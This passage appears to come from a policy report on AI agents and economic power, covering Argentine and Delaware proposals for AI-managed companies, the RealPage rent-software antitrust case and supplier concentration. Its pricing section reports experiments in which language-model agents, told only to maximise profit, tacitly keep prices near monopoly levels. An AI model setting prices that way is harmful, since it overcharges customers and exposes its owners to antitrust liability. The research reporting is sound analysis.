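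Giving an AI agent's business its own legal personality creates a fund for victims, which helps if the alternative is anonymous software with no owner and no money. The case is much weaker against the usual alternative, a person or company that runs the agent and is liable for what it does. If legal personality comes with limited liability, victims may lose their claim on that operator, who may be far richer than the business. Milei could answer this by offering legal personality without limited liability, but he defends the limited liability company as such and quotes Harari's praise of it in *Sapiens*.

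In *Nexus* (2024), Harari imagined an incorporated AI that grows rich and spends its money on politics, as US corporations are already allowed to do. Milei says he is more worried about states, because only governments have a monopoly of power, whereas a company must compete and is always "one step away from irrelevance". But a company can influence a government without a monopoly of power, by paying lobbyists, funding campaigns or threatening to move its factory. Human-owned companies do all of this too, so Harari's point is strongest for a company with no owners, which would have no dividends to pay and could spend its whole profit on keeping the law favourable. A ban on political spending by automated companies would partly answer the objection, but Milei does not propose one.

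**Punishment.** Milei points to an apparent contradiction in Harari's argument. By Milei's account, Harari argues that an AI will be reckless because nobody can send it to prison, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death to it. Milei infers that an AI has more at stake than a human executive and would stay within the law. He cites Isaac Asimov's story about a politician who may be a robot, and expects AI firms to be more risk-averse than people.

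The two claims can both be true. Someone who will do anything to avoid bankruptcy may hide losses or bet the remaining money on a long shot, especially when the company is nearly broke. Bankruptcy is also a blunt punishment, because it is equally severe whether the company owes its victims slightly more than it has or a thousand times more. An AI probably would not experience it as death either, since the model that managed the failed company might still be running hundreds of others. The threat of bankruptcy did not stop Claudius from selling metal cubes at a loss. That was one weak model in an office shop, but it is some evidence against Milei's view.

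**Loopholes.** Harari also fears that AI will be unusually good at finding gaps in the law. Milei replies that people exploit loopholes too, that legislators can close them, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Enron is an awkward example for him because its former chief executive went to prison. Milei promises that autonomous firms will face the same penalties as companies with dishonest human managers, but software cannot be imprisoned. A widely used model could also exploit a loophole for thousands of companies within days, long before a legislature could act, whereas a human adviser would sell it to one client after another.

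Milei thinks AI lowers the barriers to starting a business, so firms should become smaller and more numerous, and personhood for AI companies may be an "antidote" to concentration. He may be right about the number of firms. An agent that does the accounts, purchasing and customer service would let one person open a firm that used to need ten. But power over these firms could still be concentrated, because a thousand of them could belong to one investor or depend on the same two or three suppliers of AI models.

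According to The Next Web, Milei himself compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, a seventeenth-century trading company. Harari took up the comparison and pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the city the Dutch built on the ruins. Milei objects that the company could do this only because the Dutch state had given it the power to govern territory, wage war and sign treaties. An AI company would have no such powers, and a court could dissolve it.

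He is right about the history, and this is probably his best reply. Registering an ordinary company does not give it an army. But by his account the danger lies in what governments delegate to companies, and they still delegate a great deal, including prisons, border checks and military software. Argentina's bill would not by itself give an AI company any of these jobs, but it would not stop a later minister from doing so either.

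### The Delaware draft

Delaware's plan is more cautious and much more detailed. It matters because more than two million companies have their legal home there. A resolution sent the matter to the state's AI Commission, which, Delaware News reported, was to draft the legislation. The resulting 36-page bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), whose manager must be an AI agent that works "without routine human supervision or intervention".

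AICs could exist only inside a 30-month trial, or regulatory sandbox, and each company would have up to 24 months to complete its test. A committee including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would choose the participants. The committee could exempt them from particular state laws and licences if the responsible agency agreed, but consumer protection and criminal law would still apply. An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

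Every AIC must have exactly one member, who owns it and takes the profits. Nay has publicly defended the plan with Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the member as "a person or an entity". For the trial, however, the draft allows only entities organised in Delaware to be members, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. The owner of every AIC in the trial would therefore be another company or a similar body with its own limited liability, so the people behind it would be one step further removed from the AIC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also write that an AIC can sue at its agent's direction, but under the draft only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights.

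The member can dissolve the AIC at any time, replace the agent, or change how the agent works. Before joining the trial, it must swear that it has the technical ability to shut the agent down. The Secretary of State can also suspend the whole test immediately if she has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. An AIC in the trial would fall well short of decisive influence, because several people could easily stop it.

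One provision, however, could make it more expensive to give up the AI. If an AIC loses its manager, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new AI agent within 30 days, and a court may dissolve an AIC that goes 30 days without one. An owner who decided that people should run the business instead would have to move it into a different kind of company. That would be a nuisance for a small test but expensive for a large business with thousands of contracts.

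Software has no state of mind for a court to examine, so the draft also presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training", and that it intended the consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. The first presumption covers a great deal for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, so an AIC could hardly plead that its manager did not know about a regulation.

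The agent must document everything it does in a signed record, which the state's administrator can inspect. Outsiders would see very little of these records, because whatever participants submit to the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law, as Quinn (2026) stresses in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Officials could share the records with other agencies, and the committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say the purpose is to test this kind of commerce "in daylight". Customers would know that they were dealing with an AI company, but a journalist who wanted to compare complaints against ten AICs would probably have to wait for the final report.

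### Who pays for a $2 million accident

The member must give the AIC enough funding to keep it "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the company must have enough capital for its line of business, be able to pay its debts as they fall due, and have assets that exceed its debts by at least a minimum sum. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the company must hold at least that much in cash. In return, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts merely because it owns the company, or for the agent's acts merely because the AIC was its instrument, provided the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. The member loses this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

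Suppose an AIC arranges refrigerated transport for pharmacies. It has $100,000 in cash and no debts, and the minimum sum is $50,000. Its agent misreads a warning and lets $2 million worth of vaccines spoil. Nobody has committed fraud, and transport was the company's stated purpose.

The AIC first pays out its $100,000, which leaves the pharmacies short by $1.9 million. They turn to the member, which invokes its liability shield. But the pharmacies have a good answer, because the member must also make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors may enforce that duty. With a $2 million debt, the AIC would need assets of more than $2.05 million to count as adequately capitalised, so the member would owe it a little over $1.95 million. Read this way, the duty to fund the company largely cancels the shield.

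The member would reply that the shield protects it from paying the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". It could also dissolve the AIC and argue that the duty to keep the company funded had ended. The draft does not settle which provision takes priority. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who mainly drafted it, told Spotlight Delaware that the aim is to ensure owners "are not automatically liable" for the company's debts. That favours the member, but creditors' specific right to enforce contributions favours the pharmacies. The pharmacies could also argue that $100,000 was never enough capital for a business that handles millions of dollars' worth of vaccines. If they were right, the member could not rely on the shield against claims over the agent's acts.

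Even someone who wins in court might recover little, because the member is itself a company and may not have the money. The committee would ask for proof that an applicant has adequate capital before admitting it, but the company could spend or transfer that money later. The table compares outcomes under the draft and under two possible reforms, assuming for the reforms that the shield holds.

| Rule | AIC pays | Member pays | Insurer pays | Pharmacies lose |
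|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, shield holds | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $1.9 million |
| Draft, duty to fund enforced, rich member | $100,000 | $1.9 million | $0 | $0 |
| Draft, duty to fund enforced, member has $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $1.85 million |
| Reform: compulsory $1 million insurance | $100,000 | $0 | $1 million | $900,000 |
| Reform: $500,000 minimum capital | $500,000 | $0 | $0 | $1.5 million |

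A capital rule is simple, but it ties up a lot of money. To cover the whole loss, every AIC of this kind would have to keep $2 million in the bank. Insurance spreads the cost. If one such company in a hundred had a $2 million accident each year, full cover would cost each of them about $20,000 a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. The insurer would also have a reason to test a company's agent before insuring the company, and to charge more if the agent was error-prone. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it.

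Insurance has weaknesses too. Insurers rely on accidents being mostly independent, but a hundred AICs running on the same model could all misread the same warning on the same weekend, costing $200 million. Liability policies also commonly exclude harm that the insured intended. The draft presumes that an agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts, so an insurer might cite that presumption to refuse payment. Delaware could prevent this by adding a sentence that limits the presumption to claims against the AIC.

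Delaware's draft is clearer about who can be sued than about whether the victim gets paid. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach lists basic conditions for the law to work when AI agents act, including an identifiable responsible party, a traceable cause and available funds. The draft does fairly well on identification, through its registration numbers and its log of the agent's actions, but it is weak on funds.

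### Congress, the defence and the states that said no

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026. He asked for documents on the plan, including safety assessments and details of industry involvement, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, said more narrowly that the shield seemed too generous and that its supporters had not properly justified it, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited by TechSpot.

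Comer's interest in industry involvement is understandable, because Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes that the plan's public defence came from Norm Ai's founder and the official who would run the trial. The state has an interest too, since taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit", and she hopes to move the AIC into permanent law if the trial goes well.

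Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail. They say autonomous commerce is already possible and will move offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court can reach, unless an American state gives it a legal way to operate accountably. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the plan, says agents already make transactions and no party is clearly accountable when something goes wrong.

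The offshore argument is weaker than it sounds, because an operator who wants to hide from the courts will not apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The trial will instead attract companies that were willing to obey the law anyway. They may still teach the state something useful about how agents fail, but the state could learn most of that without a liability shield, by keeping owners responsible for their agents. Supporters would answer that fewer companies would then apply, and Zeberkiewicz describes the shield as the incentive to take part. They are probably right, but that incentive would leave customers and bystanders to bear some of the losses from the experiment.

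Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature as of 19 November. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

Other states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho declared in 2022 that AI "shall not be granted personhood", North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies in 2024 from granting or recognising AI legal personhood. These laws also cover things like animals and natural features, and campaigns for the rights of rivers motivated them at least as much as fear of AI did. They would stop an AI agent from owning a warehouse in its own name, but a Delaware AIC could probably still buy the warehouse and let its agent run it, because the legal person would be the company.

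## Rival firms that let shared software set their prices

Software can steer companies without owning or managing them, and no new law is needed. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. Its two main programs covered properties with about 3 million apartments, according to the US Justice Department, which sued the company in August 2024. The department alleged that rival landlords had stopped competing properly on rent because they were all getting recommendations from the same software.

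### How the rent software worked

RealPage settled before a trial, so the Justice Department's amended complaint (Federal Register, 2025) is the prosecutors' version of events, though it quotes RealPage's executives and sales material at length.

Landlords who used YieldStar or its successor, AI Revenue Management, gave RealPage a nightly feed of data on each of their apartments. It included the rent after discounts, the length of the lease and the number of people who had visited or applied. Competitors cannot get most of this from advertisements. RealPage also used data from its other products, which covered more than 16 million units, including many whose owners set rents by hand. Each month it made over 50,000 phone calls to ask landlords about their rents and vacancies.

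The software combined the data with forecasts of how many people would apply and how many tenants would renew. Each day it recommended a rent for each group of apartments with the same floor plan. Rules called guardrails then adjusted the recommendation. Prosecutors said that it could not fall below a minimum based on competitors' rents but could exceed the corresponding maximum. When one landlord raised its rents, the software nudged competing landlords to raise theirs. RealPage told one client that competitors' data could reveal days when "we may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase".

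RealPage also monitored whether landlords followed the recommendations and pressed them to stop offering concessions such as a free month's rent. Many landlords turned on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically. A RealPage vice president said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

Former RealPage employees told reporters in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the software's suggestions, a figure the company called greatly exaggerated. But the acceptance rate is a poor measure of the software's influence. Suppose competition would produce a rent of $2,000 and the software recommends $2,100. If landlords accept half the recommendations and take $20 off the rest, the acceptance rate is only 50%, but the average rent is $2,090 because the landlords who rejected the recommendation still started from it.

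### RealPage's defence and the settlements

RealPage called the government's claims "devoid of merit", Fortune (2024) reported. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. That could be true of some buildings, since an empty apartment earns nothing and a good forecast might persuade an owner to cut the rent early. Prosecutors cited a landlord who began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since rents might have risen anyway, or the landlord might have been charging too little before.

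RealPage told prospective clients that its data would help their properties outperform competitors by 2 to 7%. If every landlord in a district bought its software, they could all charge more, even though they could not all outperform each other.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. It would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms, which RealPage had to follow even before a judge approved them:

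- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject any recommendation, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting.
- Each landlord must choose its own settings for automatic acceptance, and its own limits on price changes, which must allow rents to fall as far as they can rise.
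- A monitor will check compliance for three years, within a term of seven years that the government may end after four.

The renters' own lawsuits ended in October 2026. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court approved the settlements but quotes a legal expert who called them "not the final word necessarily". The nearly $360 million comes to roughly $120 for each of the 3 million apartments, before lawyers' fees, for claims that cover about seven years. A tenant overcharged by $10 a month would lose that much in one year. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, said that the court had not decided who was right.

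RealPage argues that its deal with the Justice Department resolves a group of states' claims against it, but the states have asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The landlord LivCor, a Blackstone subsidiary, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. At least nine local governments have passed their own rules, according to Bisnow's *RealPage Is Ready To Hit Back*.

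The government had a relatively easy case because every landlord had signed a contract with RealPage. The main American law against price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies only to agreements. If two firms watch each other's prices and both keep them high without agreeing to, they have usually not broken it.

### Two shops that never speak

Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects that a price cut would start a price war. The following example applies simple numbers to the demand formula and strategy from the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

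Two shops sell rival brands of headphones, which cost them $10 a pair. Each shop sells 40 pairs a week, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's. If both charge $20, each sells 20 pairs and makes a $200 profit. Neither can earn more by changing only its own price, so this is the competitive price. If one person owned both shops, she would charge $25.

| Shop A charges | Shop B charges | A's weekly profit | B's weekly profit |
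|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $200 | $200 |
| $25 | $25 | $225 | $225 |
| $20 | $25 | $250 | $150 |

Suppose both shops charge $25 and shop A makes $225 a week. Shop A could drop its price to $20 and make $250 this week. But shop B would see the cut and match it, and from then on A would make only $200 a week.

Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on how much A values future profits. Let d be the value today of a dollar that arrives next week. Keeping the price high forever is worth 225/(1 − d), and undercutting is worth 250 + 200d/(1 − d). Keeping it high is at least as good when d is 0.5 or more. A firm that expects to stay in business would put d very close to 1, so it would keep the price high. The price war doesn't have to last forever to deter the cut. If B charged $20 for two weeks and then went back to $25, A would make $650 over the three weeks instead of $675.

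The shops can also reach $25 without talking. Shop A raises its price first and makes $150 that week, $50 less than before. If B follows a week later, A recovers the $50 over the next two weeks. B has a reason to follow if it expects A to go back to its old price otherwise. Once both shops charge $25, customers pay $5 more per pair, and the shops together sell 30 pairs a week instead of 40.

This arrangement breaks down if a shop is about to close and cares only about this week, or if the shops cannot see each other's prices. It is also harder to sustain with more sellers. Researchers have tested all of these conditions on pricing software.

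### Learning algorithms and petrol stations

Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed in 2020 that simple programs could learn to behave like the two shops. In their simulations, competing firms set prices using Q-learning, an older technique in which a program learns by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. Nobody told the programs to cooperate. After enough practice, they charged more than the competitive price, and they responded to a price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several rounds.

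But the practice takes a very long time, and later work found that the result depends on details of the set-up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, in a simulated market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Most pairs ended near the competitive price, but two copies of the UCB algorithm stayed close to the maximum. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 rounds to settle, which would take more than 1,600 years at one price a day.

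German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from about 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad and three co-authors could not observe which stations used the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station priced, such as more frequent adjustments. According to Keppo and colleagues' summary, profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. If it had merely helped stations predict demand, a station should have gained from it regardless of what its neighbours did. The pattern fits weaker competition better, though it depends on the researchers having correctly inferred which stations used the software.

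### Language models as pricing agents

Language models do not need 600,000 rounds, because they already have general knowledge of business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in charge of rival firms for 300 rounds. Each agent received the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention that its competitor was a machine. The agents could not send each other messages.

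The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, which is about 1.47 in this market, while a monopolist would charge about 1.92. Agents reminded about lower prices averaged 1.69, roughly halfway between the two. Agents given the profitability version charged more, and their combined profits came close to a monopolist's. The effect remained after two years of progress in AI. When the researchers repeated the profitability version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

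The agents' notes sometimes mentioned a wish to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, since a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does.

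Keppo and colleagues tested how well high prices persist when the sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model (anyone with the hardware can download and run it). They made agents "patient" or "myopic" by telling them to maximise profit over a long or short period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
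| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One agent with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2 to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results agree with the example of the two shops. Impatience, poor information and a fourth or fifth competitor all weaken the arrangement. Three agents reached higher prices than two, though they took longer to get there. The least reassuring result is that when a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Using different AI models may therefore protect customers less than one would hope, particularly if most of the models come from a few suppliers.

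The two studies' results seem to conflict on how much patience affects prices. Fish and colleagues told some agents that early profit was better than late profit, but those agents' prices hardly changed. The results probably differ because this instruction was only a mild hint, whereas the myopic agents in the other study had a different goal.

Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of model could keep prices high or push them down, depending on its set-up. Agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they saw every past price, including their rival's, and chose a new price each round. They drove prices down almost to cost when they saw only a summary of their own results and revised their plans every 25 rounds. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history made the most difference, although individual runs varied a lot.

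In one run, an agent faced a crude program that raised its price after every sale and cut it after every failure to sell. The agent began matching the program's price in the third round, so both made sales and the program kept raising its price. By round 21 both were charging the maximum. Another opponent was harder to lead to higher prices because it stayed just below the agent's price. It took 71% of the profits until the agent stopped trying after about 200 rounds.

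These results support the Justice Department's decision to restrict the data that RealPage can use, but also show a gap in the settlement. The agents in the experiments never saw a rival's private leases. They needed only posted prices to keep their own prices high, and the settlement lets RealPage's software use public data. If landlords each bought a separate language-model agent, the agents could perhaps keep rents high just by reading advertised rents, and prosecutors would have no shared contract to challenge.

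### What the landlords delegated

Landlords could refuse RealPage's recommendations, or cancel the software and set rents by hand, as some of their competitors did. The software therefore probably did not have decisive influence over any single landlord, but it did influence local markets. Moving across the street did little to help a tenant who disliked the rent if the building there used the same program. If one landlord had stopped using the software, that would not have changed much for tenants either, unless many others stopped too.

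Applying a figure like 22% to actual rents would be a mistake because the simulated markets have a handful of sellers and a fixed demand formula, while a city may have hundreds of landlords whose apartments all differ. But some differences might make high rents easier to sustain. New buildings take years to complete, and tenants respond slowly because moving is expensive. The petrol study is more useful here because it covers real stations, but it can't show how language models would behave in their place.

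When a landlord accepted recommendations automatically, the software set the rent unless someone intervened, but it was serving human aims. Landlords paid steep fees for the software because they wanted more revenue, which RealPage's executives promised them. The language-model agents also followed their instructions, which were to make money in the long run. But they found the method themselves, so an owner could profit from something close to a cartel without having decided to join one. In May 2026 a senior Justice Department official warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", in a speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

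When Keppo and colleagues ran further tests with GPT-5-mini, the agents responded to instructions to avoid collusion. They might not have if they had been pursuing goals of their own. An owner who wanted competitive prices could probably get them by telling the agents not to collude, but few owners have a reason to do so.

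## Concentration among the companies that supply AI

RealPage could influence rents across a district because rival landlords had bought the same software. Businesses of all kinds now buy AI models from a few companies, which depend on even fewer makers of chips and chipmaking machines.

### From chips to applications

The supply chain has four main layers. Chip companies design and make processors. Data-centre owners, mostly large cloud companies, buy the processors and rent out computing power. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that power to train frontier models and run them for customers. Other companies build applications, such as coding assistants, on the models.

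*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracted business relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most connections. Chip and data-centre companies were mainly suppliers, while US federal agencies and the US military were mainly buyers. The search started from 36 model developers and missed private deals, so it probably exaggerates the developers' importance.

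The AI supply chain is most concentrated near its start. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and one company supplies about 86% of AI processors. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. A factory that needs gallium has to stop if it cannot get any, whereas if gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise would add less than 1% to that cost.

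Ownership of data centres is somewhat less concentrated. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of theirs. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, which also develop competing models.

Akimitsu argues that the public debate concentrates on the models and neglects the layers behind them, which have fewer suppliers. That criticism is fair if the worry is a sudden shortage, which ASML could cause by withholding its chipmaking machines. But ASML has no say in the advice a bank or a ministry gets from a model. The model's developer can shape that advice, so the model layer matters more to the question of who steers companies and states.

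### Market shares

The newest estimates of market share come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual study by a venture capital firm. It covers business spending through programming interfaces, which let a company's own software send work to a model. Menlo estimates that Anthropic received 55% of this spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. In Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025), Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% in total.

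Menlo has invested in Anthropic over several funding rounds (TechBriefly, 2025). Another venture firm, a16z, has invested in OpenAI, and its survey found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Each firm's survey therefore put the company it had invested in first. Neither firm is neutral, but bias may not explain the difference, since a16z ran its survey earlier and asked 100 technology chiefs at very large companies.

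Payment records show a closer race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp, which issues company cards, found that 44.8% of its business customers paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). But these figures count a small bakery the same as a bank, and 1% of businesses account for 80% of the two laboratories' revenue.

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. On Menlo's figures:

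- 2025: 40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770
- 2026: 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The smaller suppliers would add at most 144 points to the index in 2025 and 25 in 2026. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. That threshold comes from 2023 guidelines, which Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes as still shaping merger review. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same level of concentration. That number fell from 3.6 to 2.5 in a year.

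The technology chiefs in the a16z survey expected OpenAI to have 53% of the market in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Those shares give an index of 3,457. The two investors, Menlo and a16z, disagree about which company leads, but both sets of figures put the market far above the threshold.

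The table compares Menlo's figures with Akimitsu's for other layers.

| Market | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 19% | 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Business spending on models, 2025 | 40% | 2,770 |
| Business spending on models, 2026 | 55% | 4,067 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% | 8,100 |
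| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% | 10,000 |

The first row is the best evidence that the model market is competitive. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, so it attracts customers who find it easiest to switch. Its figures also count tokens, the small pieces of text by which suppliers charge, and a cheap model can process many of them for little money. Spending is probably a better guide to influence, because companies tend to pay more for models they trust with difficult work, but neither measure counts decisions.

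### What favours the largest suppliers

Training a model costs the same whether ten customers use it or ten million. If two laboratories each spend $10 billion on training a model and 40 cents per dollar of sales on running it, one with $50 billion in sales makes a $20 billion profit, while one with $10 billion in sales loses $4 billion. The larger one can then afford to spend twice as much on training its next model. Menlo estimates that companies were spending $102.5 billion a year on developing models in 2026, according to a Chinese news report on its study, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

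A newcomer also needs investors and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic took more than 60% of the venture capital committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). To run its own data centres, a newcomer would need electricity, and Akimitsu notes that a typical new US power plant waits about five years for a grid connection. However, Epoch AI estimates that the top laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's existing computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10 to 15%.

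Customers may find it expensive to switch suppliers. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the typical large company signed one contract for a frontier model in 2024 and sent all its work through that model. Suppose such a company pays $1 million a year, a rival would charge 20% less, and retesting all its software on the rival's model would cost $300,000. The switch would take 18 months to pay for itself, and by then a third supplier might be better. eMarketer reports that many companies avoid this problem by using several models at once. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic taking a hard line on discounts, which a company can do only if it expects most customers to stay. Anthropic's stance also gave OpenAI an opening to offer better terms.

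The laboratories are moving into applications too. According to Menlo, annual sales of their coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, out of a $34 billion market for AI coding tools. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies have 70% of that market. Independent coding companies nearly tripled their sales, but many buy models from the laboratories they compete with.

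The most worrying possibility is that a leading model helps build its successor, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better algorithms already cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year. A laboratory whose AI found such improvements faster might extend its lead over competitors.

Whether AI that speeds up research would widen a leading laboratory's lead depends on when its rivals got similar help. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead, and its newest model doubles the speed of its research. If its rival never builds such a model, the lead after a year is 18 months of ordinary progress. If the rival builds an equally good model six months after the leader, the lead after a year is only 12 months of ordinary progress. The rival, now also working at double speed, can cover that in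 six months, so it is no further behind in time than when it started. To get further ahead, the leader needs some other advantage, such as enough money to buy up the computing power that its rival needs.

### Cheap models and changes of rank

According to 岳, open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, against about $0.70 for closed models. Open-weight models' share of US companies' token use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. The price gap explains nearly all of the difference between 19% of tokens and 4% of spending, since at those average prices, 19% of the tokens would account for about 4% of the money.

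Many American companies buy Chinese models. Customers were moving to them even before the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 (Axios, 2026, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*). Among businesses that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July (Fortune, 2026). The Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models, and warned that removing the models later would take years (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

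Mistral, a French company, and Amazon have released new alternatives to the Chinese models. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon released those of Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Amazon can afford to give a model away because customers may pay to run it in Amazon's data centres.

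The leaders also change places quickly. Menlo estimates that OpenAI had 50% of the market in 2023, when Anthropic had 12% and Google 7%. Google's share then tripled to 21% before falling to 9%. *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, OpenRouter users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month, and that the share of Ramp's customers paying Elon Musk's SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%.

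OpenAI lost nearly half its market share in two years, which is good evidence that customers have not, so far, become too dependent on a supplier to leave. But the market was already highly concentrated in 2023, with an index of at least 2,693, and has become more concentrated since. Businesses have moved from one large supplier to another, and a regulator or customer still has only two or three companies to deal with.

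### From money to politics

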